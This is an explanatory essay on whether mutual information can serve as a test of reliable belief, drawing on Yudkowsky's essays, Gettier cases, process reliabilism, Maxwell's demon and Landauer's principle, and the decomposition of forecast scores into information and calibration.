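# What makes a processor of evidence correct: mutual information as a test of reliable belief

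## What it means for a belief to carry information

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, is how knowing something differs from merely happening to be right. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers have looked for the difference in the relation between a belief and the part of the world it is about, and have put less weight on the reasons the believer can offer. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a measure of one such relation, called mutual information. It is the average number of bits by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A thermometer has mutual information with the temperature of a room, and a photograph has it with the scene in front of the camera. A person's beliefs normally have it with the facts. It is less clear whether this is enough to make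 a source of beliefs a good one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What is Evidence?* (2007) gives a popular version of the idea, using the example of someone whose shoelaces come untied in the street. Sunlight reflects off the laces and reaches the retina, nerve impulses travel to the visual areas of the brain, and the brain builds a three-dimensional model in which it recognises an untied lace. This chain of causes leads the person to believe that the laces are untied. Had they been tied, the light would have arrived in a different pattern and the person would have formed a different belief.

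On this account, evidence is an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect" with the target, which is whatever one wants to know about. "Entangled" here means that causes running between the two leave them in correlated states, and has nothing to do with quantum physics. The event has to happen differently when the target is different. A machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers is useless if it beeps at losing ones as well. In Yudkowsky's technical version, there must be Shannon mutual information between the event and the target, relative to one's current uncertainty about both.

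The dependence can also spread. Light from the laces barely changes a rock it falls on, so the rock provides little evidence about them, but the same light changes photographic film, so the photograph becomes evidence too. A belief can also become evidence, as can a remark to a friend over the phone. But Yudkowsky says entanglement is contagious "when processed correctly", and the essay never defines correct processing. If it is any processing that preserves the dependence, then film already processes evidence correctly and nothing more is required. Yudkowsky seems to want more than that, since the essay treats "my belief is not entangled with reality" as equivalent to "my belief is not accurate". One reader objected in the comments that someone who always mistakes tied laces for untied ones, and the reverse, has just as much entanglement as anyone else. But if correct processing means the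 kind that yields knowledge, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.

### Entropy, mutual information and the ensemble

The mathematics is short. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of how uncertain one is about an outcome when one knows only the probabilities. Given a few natural requirements (for instance, that more equally likely outcomes should mean more uncertainty), a single form of measure survives, the entropy. For a target T with possible states t it is

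H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, give a concrete reading: someone who knows the probabilities and asks yes-or-no questions in the best possible order will need, on average, between H and H + 1 questions to find the answer.

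Now let B be the belief that an observer ends up with. The conditional entropy H(T|B) is the uncertainty about the target that remains, on average, once one knows what the observer believes. Mutual information is the difference:

I(B;T) = H(T) − H(T|B)

Suppose that the laces are untied half the time, and that an observer gets them right 90% of the time, whichever state they are in. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

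| | Laces untied | Laces tied |
|---|---|---|
| Observer believes "untied" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Observer believes "tied" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before anyone consults the observer, the uncertainty about the laces is H(T) = 1 bit. Afterwards there is a 90% chance that the laces are as the observer believes and a 10% chance that they are not, which leaves

H(T|B) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

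So I(B;T) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. An observer who is right nine times in ten removes only a little over half of the uncertainty.

A processor that is right 90% of the time may convey much less information than that figure suggests. Information theory has distinguished accuracy from information since its start, when Shannon gave the example of a telegraph line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with one in a hundred arriving wrong. Subtracting the errors would give a rate of 990 bits a second, but the true rate is 919, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the noise is so bad that what arrives has no connection with what was sent, about half the symbols will still be right by luck. Subtracting the errors would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, although the line transmits no information and the recipient could do as well by flipping a coin.

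Mutual information is an average over an *ensemble*, meaning a range of situations together with their probabilities. Changing the ensemble therefore changes the figure, even if the observer's eyesight stays the same. Suppose the same observer visits a town where people tie their laces carefully and only one pair in a hundred is undone. In a thousand looks there will be 10 untied pairs, of which the observer spots 9, and 990 tied pairs, of which the observer mistakes 99 for untied. The observer is still right 90% of the time, but the mutual information has dropped from 0.531 bits to about 0.025, out of a possible 0.081, and only 9 of the observer's 108 beliefs that a pair is untied are true.

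Mutual information also depends on whose probabilities are used. Yudkowsky's parenthesis makes it relative to the inquirer's own uncertainty, but then we cannot use it to judge whether the inquirer's beliefs are any good. Another reader of *What is Evidence?* gave the example of a person who abandons a car journey because a black cat has crossed the road. By that person's own probabilities, the cat and the coming misfortune share plenty of information. To judge the belief, we need to know whether misfortune really is more frequent after black cats, so the probabilities have to be frequencies in the world, or at least tendencies in it. The calculations above treat them this way.

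Mutual information is also symmetric: I(B;T) = I(T;B). The laces carry exactly as many bits about the belief as the belief carries about the laces. The formula therefore doesn't represent causes or their direction, although causation is central to Yudkowsky's plain-English wording. It also doesn't represent what the belief means. Shannon openly set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, but it is harder to see how a theory of belief could ignore it.

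And mutual information belongs to a process, never to a single belief. An equivalent formula, which Latham and Roudi use as their definition, makes this easy to see:

I(B;T) = Σ p(b,t) log₂ [ p(b,t) / (p(b) p(t)) ]

Each combination of belief and fact contributes its own term to the mutual information. In the first town, the value is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about +0.85 bits, when the observer is right and log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −2.32 bits, when the observer is wrong. Weighted nine to one, these average to 0.531 bits again. A value can be given for a single occasion, such as this morning's look at the laces, but it still depends on the frequencies for all the other looks, and the total is positive even though it includes every mistake. Knowing that a process has positive mutual information with its target therefore doesn't establish whether the belief it has just produced is true.

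Latham and Roudi loosely state the data processing inequality as the rule that post-processing cannot increase information. If the observer's belief depends on the laces only through the light L that reaches the eye, then I(B;T) ≤ I(L;T). The brain can keep or lose the information in the light, but it cannot add to it without a second source, such as a memory of having tied a double knot. So processing evidence correctly cannot mean adding information to the signal. At most it could mean preserving what is there, and a brain could preserve all of it and still draw the wrong conclusion. Yudkowsky argues separately, from thermodynamics, that accurate belief requires information, but it would take another argument to show that information is enough for accurate belief.

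### Knowledge, justification and reliable processes

On the traditional view, a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions are not enough. He imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for believing it, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it. Gettier assumes that one can be justified in believing something false, and that justification passes from a belief to whatever one correctly deduces from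 it. Such examples are now called Gettier cases. PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem* describes many attempts to defend the traditional definition against them, and many replies that these attempts fail.

A different tradition starts from how the belief came about. In *Knowledge*, a short note written in 1929 and published in 1931, after his death, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang, 2025) shows that this idea was part of a wider view. Ramsey held that we can directly praise or blame a single opinion only for being true or false, but that we can also judge it indirectly, by the mental habit that led to it. On this view, a reasonable opinion comes from a habit that tends to lead to truth.

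The standard statement of process reliabilism came half a century later, in Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman argued that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce error much of the time, whereas ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly at 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because clear views at short range lead to fewer mistakes. Even perfect logic can yield falsehoods from false premises, so Goldman requires only that an inference usually lead to truth when its premises are true, and that the premises themselves be justified. He leaves vague how high the truth ratio (the share of a process's beliefs that are true) must be, because our ordinary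 idea of justification is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it need not be 100% but presumably must be well above 50%.

Goldman's paper comes close to the information-theoretic idea in two ways. Reliability, like mutual information, is a property of a type of process, since only a type can be right 80% of the time. This raises the problem of which type a particular act of looking or reasoning belongs to. Goldman also required that the theory explain justification without using terms such as "justified", "knows" or "has good grounds", which would make the explanation circular. Truth, cause and frequency were allowed. Mutual information easily meets this requirement if its probabilities are frequencies or tendencies, and this is a large part of its appeal. The phrase "processed correctly" would first have to be defined in the permitted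 terms.

Goldman saw the 1979 theory as related in spirit to the earlier causal theory of knowledge, on which a person knows a fact only if their belief in it is causally connected to the fact in a suitable way.

All of these theories allow that a person may have a justified belief, or even knowledge, without being able to say why. Goldman's example is someone who once had excellent evidence but now remembers only the conclusion. Internalists about justification generally disagree, because they hold that what justifies a belief must be something the believer has access to, such as an experience or a reason. Externalists deny this. In Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, 50.5% of the 1,621 philosophers who responded to this question accepted or leaned towards externalism and 35.7% towards internalism, according to PhilPapers' *Epistemic justification*. A test by mutual information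 alone is externalist, because an observer can supply 0.531 bits about a pair of shoelaces without knowing what a bit is. Yudkowsky's essay is not wholly externalist, because he ends it by asking readers to give reasons why their ways of thinking should produce beliefs that mirror reality.

A processor of evidence is anything that takes in signals from the world and ends in a state that serves as a belief, such as a person, an instrument with a reader, or a program. We can ask three separate questions about it. Is it informative, meaning that I(B;T) is above zero for the ensemble in question? Is it reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true? And are those beliefs justified, or do they amount to knowledge? The answers can differ, although in everyday cases such as the shoelaces they are all yes, which makes the questions easy to confuse. The observer in the town of careful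 lace-tiers is 90% accurate but provides almost no information. Smith, who took the word of a company president and counted the coins correctly, used methods that most people would call reliable, but he still did not know who would get the job or what was in that man's pocket.

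## Maxwell's demon: does accurate belief require information?

The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches the molecules of a gas and works a small door between two chambers. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber heats up and the other cools, although nobody has done any work on the gas. That would break the second law of thermodynamics, which makes any noticeable fall in the entropy of a closed system extremely improbable. Physicists have usually asked what stops the demon. Yudkowsky's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008) assumes that something does, and uses the demon to argue that no mind can form accurate beliefs about things it has not observed.

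### The argument from the second law

The argument starts from phase space, the space of all the states a physical system could be in, with a dimension for each position and each momentum. By Liouville's theorem, a region of possible states may stretch and twist over time, but its volume stays the same. In a simple model with a finite number of states, this means two different starting states never lead to the same end state.

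Yudkowsky's model of a refrigerator cools a system Y by letting it interact with a system X. Y is equally likely to start in any of four states, while X starts in one definite state. Afterwards Y is always in state Y1, but X may be in X2, X4, X6 or X8, depending on where Y began. Y has lost 2 bits of entropy and X has gained 2. Liouville's theorem rules out a machine that puts Y into Y1 and leaves X unchanged, because it would merge four starting states into one.

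A demon M that already knows the state of some hot water Y now replaces X. The demon is in state M1 when the water is in Y1, in M2 when the water is in Y2, and so on.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| M1Y1 | M1Y1 |
| M2Y2 | M2Y1 |
| M3Y3 | M3Y1 |
| M4Y4 | M4Y1 |

Four states lead to four different states, so physics allows this, and yet the water always ends up cold. The joint entropy of the demon and the water is

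H(M,Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − I(M;Y)

which is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits before and 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 bits after. The demon has used up its mutual information in cooling the water.

A demon that guesses can't do this. If its state has nothing to do with the water's, all 16 combinations are possible and the joint entropy is 4 bits. To leave the water in Y1 every time, physics would have to map 16 combinations onto 4. A guessing demon in state M3 can still perform the operation that takes Y3 to Y1, but that operation must send Y1 to another state, such as Y3. The water then ends up in Y1 one time in four, as often as it started there. If guesses did match the water regularly, the demon could turn warm water into ice cubes and electricity. Setting aside truths of logic, Yudkowsky concludes that one system cannot gain mutual information with another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work.

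Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's remark that water gets colder when someone learns the state of its molecules, since a thermometer's reading would not change. He compared the water to a spinning flywheel, whose motion does not count as heat because we know how to extract it. By his own figures, though, the water still has 2 bits of entropy once the demon knows its state, and only the joint entropy is lower than it would otherwise be. One commenter on *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* proposed this reading, and it is enough for the argument.

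In a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky argues that anything in a mind that helps it find the truth must have some Bayesian structure, even if that structure is hard to recognize. Suppose a mind starts with no mutual information with some part of its surroundings and later has 10 bits. In between, he argues, it must have encountered evidence and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes's rule requires. A mind that never did so would be creating mutual information from nothing. Bayes's rule revises probabilities by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what was observed, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

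### What an observation costs

The claim about work is the most doubtful part of this. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a box containing a single molecule. The demon slides in a partition, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition back like a piston. This turns heat into work, up to kT ln 2 per cycle, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Many physicists thought that locating the molecule must take at least as much work. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of work, and his colleague Charles Bennett later applied this to the demon. As Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, a measurement can in principle require no work, but the demon must do work to clear its memory for the next round.

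The four-state demon shows why. Its memory starts blank, in state M1. An observation leaves M1Y1 unchanged and takes M1Y2 to M2Y2, M1Y3 to M3Y3, and M1Y4 to M4Y4. No two states merge, so entropy doesn't have to rise elsewhere.

| Stage | H(M) | H(Y) | I(M;Y) | H(M,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory blank | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After observing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After cooling the water | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
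| After clearing the memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's table begins at the second row, with a demon that already knows. Only the last step merges states. It turns four possible states into one, so the surroundings must absorb 2 bits of entropy. This produces at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K.

The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton described a demon that seems to avoid erasing its memory. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each program leaves the memory in the same state. Bennett replies that both programs then return to the same opening instruction, so two histories merge, which is equivalent to erasure. Earman and Norton also argued that Landauer's principle is unnecessary. If the demon obeys the second law, no further principle about information is needed to stop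 it, and if it does not, no such principle will help. Bennett concedes that they have a point but defends the principle as an explanation of how the law holds in this case. The same objection limits Yudkowsky's argument. It works out what follows from the modest premise that minds are physical systems like any other, but it does not independently prove that minds must observe things.

Yudkowsky knew of the point about erasure and called the distinction a matter of words and perspective. He was partly right. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, proved that neither measurement nor erasure has a minimum energy requirement of its own. In their example, the memory is a box with two compartments. If the compartments are equal, measurement takes no energy and erasing a bit takes kT ln 2. If one is four times the size of the other, erasure takes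 no energy and measurement takes kT ln 2. Together, measurement and erasure always require at least kT ln 2 for each bit of mutual information between the memory and the system it measured.

So the claim about work is false for a single observation, because a mind with blank memory to spare can learn something without doing work at the time. It holds over a full cycle, where mutual information exactly measures the minimum work required. Yudkowsky moved towards this version in the comments, when a reader raised an objection from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Shalizi argued in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic* (2004) that if entropy is simply an observer's uncertainty, it falls on average as the observer keeps updating on measurements, so time's arrow points backwards. Yudkowsky answered that measurements use work, "or at least erasure" does, and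 that a measuring device has to start in a prepared state. The blank memory in the table is that prepared state, and it fills up as uncertainty about the water falls.

However, using energy is not evidence of knowledge. Clearing a memory full of random digits takes as much energy as clearing one that recorded the water's state correctly. The amounts are also tiny: *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports that the most energy-efficient switching operations in computers of the time used about 1,000 kT.

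### Demons in the laboratory

For half a century nobody could test Landauer's bound, because the heat involved is so small. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory made from a glass bead two micrometres across, which a laser held in one of two wells. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, used a flow of water to push the bead into the well that stood for 0, and raised the barrier again. As they slowed the cycle down, the average heat levelled off at the bound, though their erasures succeeded at most about 95% of the time. Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure with a smaller particle, which they tracked with a camera and steered with electric fields so that it moved as if there were two wells. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, and the predicted value is 0.69 kT.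 In a control experiment they moved the barrier in the same way without forcing the particle into one well, and the work was only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, so the work needed for erasure comes from merging two possible states into one.

Physicists have also built working demons. Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, used two tiny metal islands at about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. A detector registered which island held an extra electron, a quick change of voltage trapped it there, and the voltage then returned slowly to its starting value while the device drew in heat. Over 2,944 cycles, the device extracted an average of 0.75 of the ideal kT ln 2 of work per cycle. They note that without the measurement, the voltage would suit the electron's position only half the time, and each cycle would consume an average of 1.55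 kT ln 2 of work. A wrong move loses more work than a right one gains, so a demon that guesses does worse than one that does nothing. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) makes the same observation about Szilard's original engine.

None of these engines violates the second law, because the measuring and control equipment uses far more energy than the engine yields. *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) still lists processing and resetting the record inside the device as a future step towards a complete demon.

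One engine is directly relevant to the claim about Bayes's rule. In *Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements* (2022), Saha, Lucero and colleagues trapped a heavy bead in water with a laser, measured its height every 20 microseconds, and raised the trap whenever the bead had jiggled upwards, so that the bead gained gravitational energy. They then made the measurements noisier. A "naive" version of the engine, which treated each reading as exact, stopped storing energy once the typical jiggle was less than about 0.7 times the typical error. A Bayesian version predicted the bead's position from earlier readings and corrected the prediction with each new reading, giving less weight to readings when they were noisier. It could store some energy at any noise level, although very little at the highest.

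The naive engine failed for the same reason that most reports of untied laces were false in the town of careful lace-tiers. Large upward jiggles are rare, while errors are as likely to be upward as downward. *Performance limits of information engines* (2024) explains that at high noise most readings above the threshold are therefore false positives. The readings still contained information, though the naive engine could not use it. For a bead in a stationary trap with this kind of noise, a single reading at the critical level carries ½ log₂(1 + 0.7²) ≈ 0.29 bits about the bead's position. Processing accounts for only part of the difference between the two engines, because the Bayesian engine also had the information in its earlier readings.

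When the readings were clear, both engines did equally well, because taking a clear reading at face value is nearly the same as applying Bayes's rule. This makes Yudkowsky's "vaguely Bayesian" condition easy to meet, and a thermometer probably meets it. The second law also doesn't support the condition's requirement about the direction in which beliefs move. The observer who always mistakes tied laces for untied ones, and the reverse, moves against Bayes's rule every time but loses no mutual information (assuming a sensible prior, since the direction of a Bayesian update depends on the prior). The physics implies only that the mind must have been in contact with evidence.

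### How much information accuracy needs

The minimum amount of information can be worked out without any physics. Suppose that the target has n possible states, and that a belief names one of them and is wrong with probability e. Someone who hears the belief and wants to know the true state could begin by asking whether the belief is right. The answer is worth h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e). If the belief is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, n − 1 candidates are left, which means at most log₂(n−1) bits. So

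H(T|B) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n−1)

This is Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano. When all n states are equally likely, H(T) is log₂ n, and the mutual information must satisfy

I(B;T) ≥ log₂ n − h(e) − e log₂(n−1)

With 16 equally likely states, a process that identifies the state correctly 90% of the time needs at least 4 − 0.469 − 0.391 = 3.14 bits of mutual information with it.

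| Share of beliefs that are right (16 equally likely states) | Least mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 3.14 |
| 99% | 3.88 |
| 100% | 4 |

With no information, the best possible rate is 1 in 16. This is the exact form of Yudkowsky's thesis, and it is a theorem. It limits accuracy this strongly only when the target is really uncertain, since someone who always names an overwhelmingly common state will usually be right without any information.

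The figures are the minimum information needed for each level of accuracy, and having that much information does not guarantee the accuracy. An observer who learns only whether the state is among the first eight or the last eight has 1 bit, but can do no better than guess among the remaining eight and be right one time in eight. Fano's inequality allows an accuracy of nearly 49% with 1 bit, but reaching it would require a process that often names the exact state and spreads its errors evenly over the other fifteen.

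### Lucky guesses and inborn beliefs

Joseph Knecht, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, objected that it confused accurate belief with knowledge. A lottery player who is sure of winning, and then wins, had an accurate belief without observing anything. A football fan who believes the Giants will win on Sunday is right if they do, though most people would deny that the fan knew it.

Another commenter replied that it is easy to avoid overconfidence but hard to be accurate. Someone who gives every possibility equal probability can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they give a certain probability happen that often, and still have no information about the world. Knecht fairly answered that this did not address the objection, because the lottery player had named a specific outcome and it happened.

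Yudkowsky's own reply is in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* (2008), where an imaginary opponent asks what would happen if he guessed the state of boiling water and happened to be right. Yudkowsky answers that this is even less likely than the water cooling one's hand by luck, and that one has to expect the guess to fail. He thus allows that the guess could be right. His reply is also persuasive largely because a glass of water has an astronomical number of possible states. A blind guess among 16 states succeeds one time in 16, and a guess about a coin flip succeeds half the time. When a reader asked about less extreme cases, Yudkowsky said that the same principle applied to lottery tickets and roulette wheels.

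He is right about the principle, provided it concerns rates. Landauer's bound is similar. Jun and colleagues recorded single erasures that used less energy than kT ln 2, because the limit applies only to the average. Information theory also gives a precise sense in which the winning guess was luck. If a belief is independent of its target, then p(b,t) = p(b)p(t), and each occasion contributes log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whether the guess is right or wrong. So Knecht's objection defeats the thesis that every accurate belief requires observation, but not the thesis that a high rate of accuracy about an uncertain target requires information. An epistemologist can use this to explain why the lottery player did not know she would win, but only by judging her belief by the process that produced it, as reliabilists do.

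Inborn beliefs are a harder case because they can be accurate repeatedly. A reader of the follow-up essay pointed out that evolution would tend to weed out creatures whose beliefs did not match the world. A person might therefore inherit accurate beliefs without having gathered any evidence for them. Another reader replied that natural selection can count as Bayesian inference, with gene frequencies as the probabilities and fitness as the evidence that revises them. The objector was not persuaded, and compared the person to someone who happens to draw an accurate map of a place they have never visited.

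The comparison fails because an inborn belief need not be true by chance, as the word "happens" implies. Suppose that an animal is born afraid of snakes because its ancestors lived among venomous ones, and animals without the fear left fewer offspring. Had the snakes been harmless, the fear would have brought no advantage and would probably not have spread. The inborn belief therefore depends on the facts through a chain of causes, much as a belief about shoelaces does, and across many lineages in many places such beliefs would carry mutual information about the surroundings. Selection is a crude channel for this information because it favors whatever increases offspring, so a false belief that keeps an animal alive will spread as well as a true one.

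This case is consistent with the requirement for information, but it contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that the mind itself must have encountered and processed the evidence, unless "the mind" includes the whole line of ancestors. The information is also about the world those ancestors lived in. By the data processing inequality, an inborn belief with no other source can carry no more information about the present than the ancestral world does. If the animal's descendants drift to an island where every snake is harmless, they will still be born just as afraid of snakes.

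## The reader who is always wrong and the believer who never looks

The island animals are wrong about snakes because nothing on the island affects what they believe. An observer can also respond closely to the facts and still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose that the observer who mistakes tied laces for untied ones, and the reverse, departs from this habit on only one look in ten. If the laces are untied half the time, the probabilities are:

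| | Laces untied | Laces tied |
|---|---|---|
| Observer believes "untied" | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Observer believes "tied" | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The numbers are the same as for the observer who is right 90% of the time, with the two rows swapped. Mutual information does not depend on how the rows are labeled, so it is again 0.531 bits. An observer who was wrong every time would supply 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the laces.

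Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* applies this to people. To be wrong about 90% of yes-or-no questions, a person would have to do "all the hard work of discriminating truth from falsehood". If someone were wrong 99% of the time, a listener could be right 99% of the time by believing the opposite of what they said. Believing the opposite works only when there are two possible answers. By Fano's inequality, someone who has to name one of 16 equally likely states can be wrong every time with as little as 0.093 bits of information about the state, because fifteen of the 16 answers are wrong.

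### Believing a test and ignoring it

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test gives a positive result for 99% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). In a population of 100,000, the typical results are:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Negative result | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

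Someone who believes every positive result will believe that 5,094 people are ill and be right about 99 of them, or 1.9%. Yet the results are informative. The uncertainty about whether a given person is ill is 0.0114 bits, and the test removes 0.0042 bits of it, more than a third. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. But the odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 50. Most positive results would be true only if more than about 5% of the people tested were ill, as might be the case in a clinic for people with symptoms.

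Someone who never looks at a test result and believes of each person that they are not ill is right 99.9% of the time. But the belief is the same for everyone, so its mutual information with illness is zero. Someone who believes every result, positive or negative, is right only 95% of the time. If we judged by truth ratio alone, we would do better to ignore the test.

The truth ratio's result is not absurd, since it is reasonable to think that a stranger does not have a rare disease. Part of the difficulty is that all-or-nothing beliefs are too coarse to represent the information the test provides. A careful reader of the results would give someone with a positive result a 1.9% chance of being ill, and someone with a negative result a chance of about 0.001%. This reader would not believe that any particular person is ill. The careful reader therefore has exactly the same all-or-nothing beliefs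 as the person who never looks, and differs only in credences, or degrees of belief.

### Scoring a credence

We can grade credences by their log loss, which is −log₂ of the credence a person gave to whatever turned out to be true. The loss is 0 bits if they were certain of the truth, 1 bit if they gave it 50%, and 3.32 bits if they gave it 10%. Yudkowsky offers two reasons for using logarithms. First, the score is *proper*, which means that people do best on average by stating the credence they actually have. If their score were just the probability they gave to the truth, they would do best by claiming to be certain of the most likely outcome. Second, two predictions should get the same total score whether we score them separately or as one joint prediction. Probabilities multiply, so the scores add up only if they are logarithmic.

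The average log loss divides into parts that explain all three cases. Let b now be the state of credence that a believer ends up in, and let q_b(t) be the credence that this state gives to the possibility t. Let p(t|b) be how often t is actually the case when the believer is in state b. Then

expected log loss = −Σ p(b,t) log₂ q_b(t)

If we divide and multiply by p(t|b) inside the logarithm, this becomes

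−Σ p(b,t) log₂ p(t|b) + Σ p(b,t) log₂ [ p(t|b) / q_b(t) ]

The first sum is the conditional entropy H(T|B), which equals H(T) − I(B;T). The second is the calibration error, the average number of bits a believer loses because the stated credences differ from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. So

expected log loss = H(T) − I(B;T) + calibration error

Suppose the inverted observer is 90% confident of each belief. The beliefs are true 10% of the time, so the calibration error is 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.536 bits. The expected loss is 1 − 0.531 + 2.536 = 3.005 bits, about three times the loss of someone who answers "50%" without looking.

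| Believer | Entropy of target | Mutual information | Calibration error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laces: right 90% of the time, 90% confident | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Laces: wrong 90% of the time, 90% confident | 1 | 0.531 | 2.536 | 3.005 |
| Laces: always says 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disease: reads the test carefully | 0.0114 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0.0072 |
| Disease: 99% sure of illness after a positive result | 0.0114 | 0.0042 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
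| Disease: gives everybody a 0.1% chance | 0.0114 | 0 | 0 | 0.0114 |

(The second reader of the test handles negative results correctly. All of the calibration error comes from the positive ones.)

Looking at the evidence therefore improves on knowing only the overall frequency if and only if the mutual information is larger than the calibration error. This means a somewhat overconfident person can still do better than someone who ignores the evidence. If the laces are untied half the time, a person who is always 90% confident does better than one who always says 50%, as long as they are right more than about 73% of the time. Yudkowsky gives an example with ten yes-or-no questions. Someone who is 90% confident of every answer and gets eight right has given the full set of correct answers a probability of about 0.4%. Someone who said 50% each time was perfectly calibrated but gave it only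 about 0.1%.

The decomposition comes from weather forecasting. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided it into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score divides in the same way when the target has finitely many possible values. The Brier score also ranks the observers in the same order as the logarithmic score does. The inverted observer gets 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.73, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, use the logarithmic version for river forecasts and call the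 resolution term "correct information" and the calibration error "wrong information".

Forecasters accept the inverted observer as an ordinary possibility. According to a forecast-checking guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a system whose forecasts are wrong still has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another. The forecasters' term "reliability" can mislead philosophers, because forecasters use it to mean calibration, while process reliabilists use it to mean a high truth ratio. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly reliable in the forecasters' sense, though, as Bröcker remarks, many people would agree that such a forecast is not very informative.

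Log loss also becomes infinite when a forecast made with complete certainty is wrong. If the person who never looks at the test is certain that nobody is ill, this happens with the first ill person, and Weijs and colleagues point out that no series of perfect forecasts afterwards can bring the average back down. One reason they give for why people still find unqualified forecasts useful is that hardly anyone takes them literally. If a forecaster says that 200 cubic metres of water a second will flow down the river, a listener might allow for 210, in effect recalibrating the forecast.

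### Decoding, and what a state means

This suggests adding a condition to the informational account, so that a correct processor must have information about its target and also decode it properly. Bröcker gives "properly" an exact meaning. In each state b, the processor should give each possibility t the credence p(t|b). This removes the calibration error, and he proves that no other forecast based only on the original one does better on average. This decoding changes the inverted observer's "90% untied" to "10% untied" and reduces the loss from 3.005 bits to 0.469. For a positive test result, it gives a 1.9% chance of illness. "Processed correctly", which *What is Evidence?* left undefined, would then have a definition that uses only frequencies and credences, as Goldman required of a theory of justification.

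A friend who knows about the inversion can learn a great deal from the observer, just as someone can read a thermometer whose scale is upside down. The observer and the friend together make a good processor of evidence, but the observer alone still has false beliefs. Weijs and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasters who leave their users to guess what they meant. Nobody can discover the inversion from the observer's reports alone, so the friend also needs some other way of finding out about the laces. Yudkowsky points out that a simple rule can correct bad calibration, whereas no simple rule can make someone better at telling true answers from false ones. But finding the rule that corrects calibration takes a record of past successes and failures.

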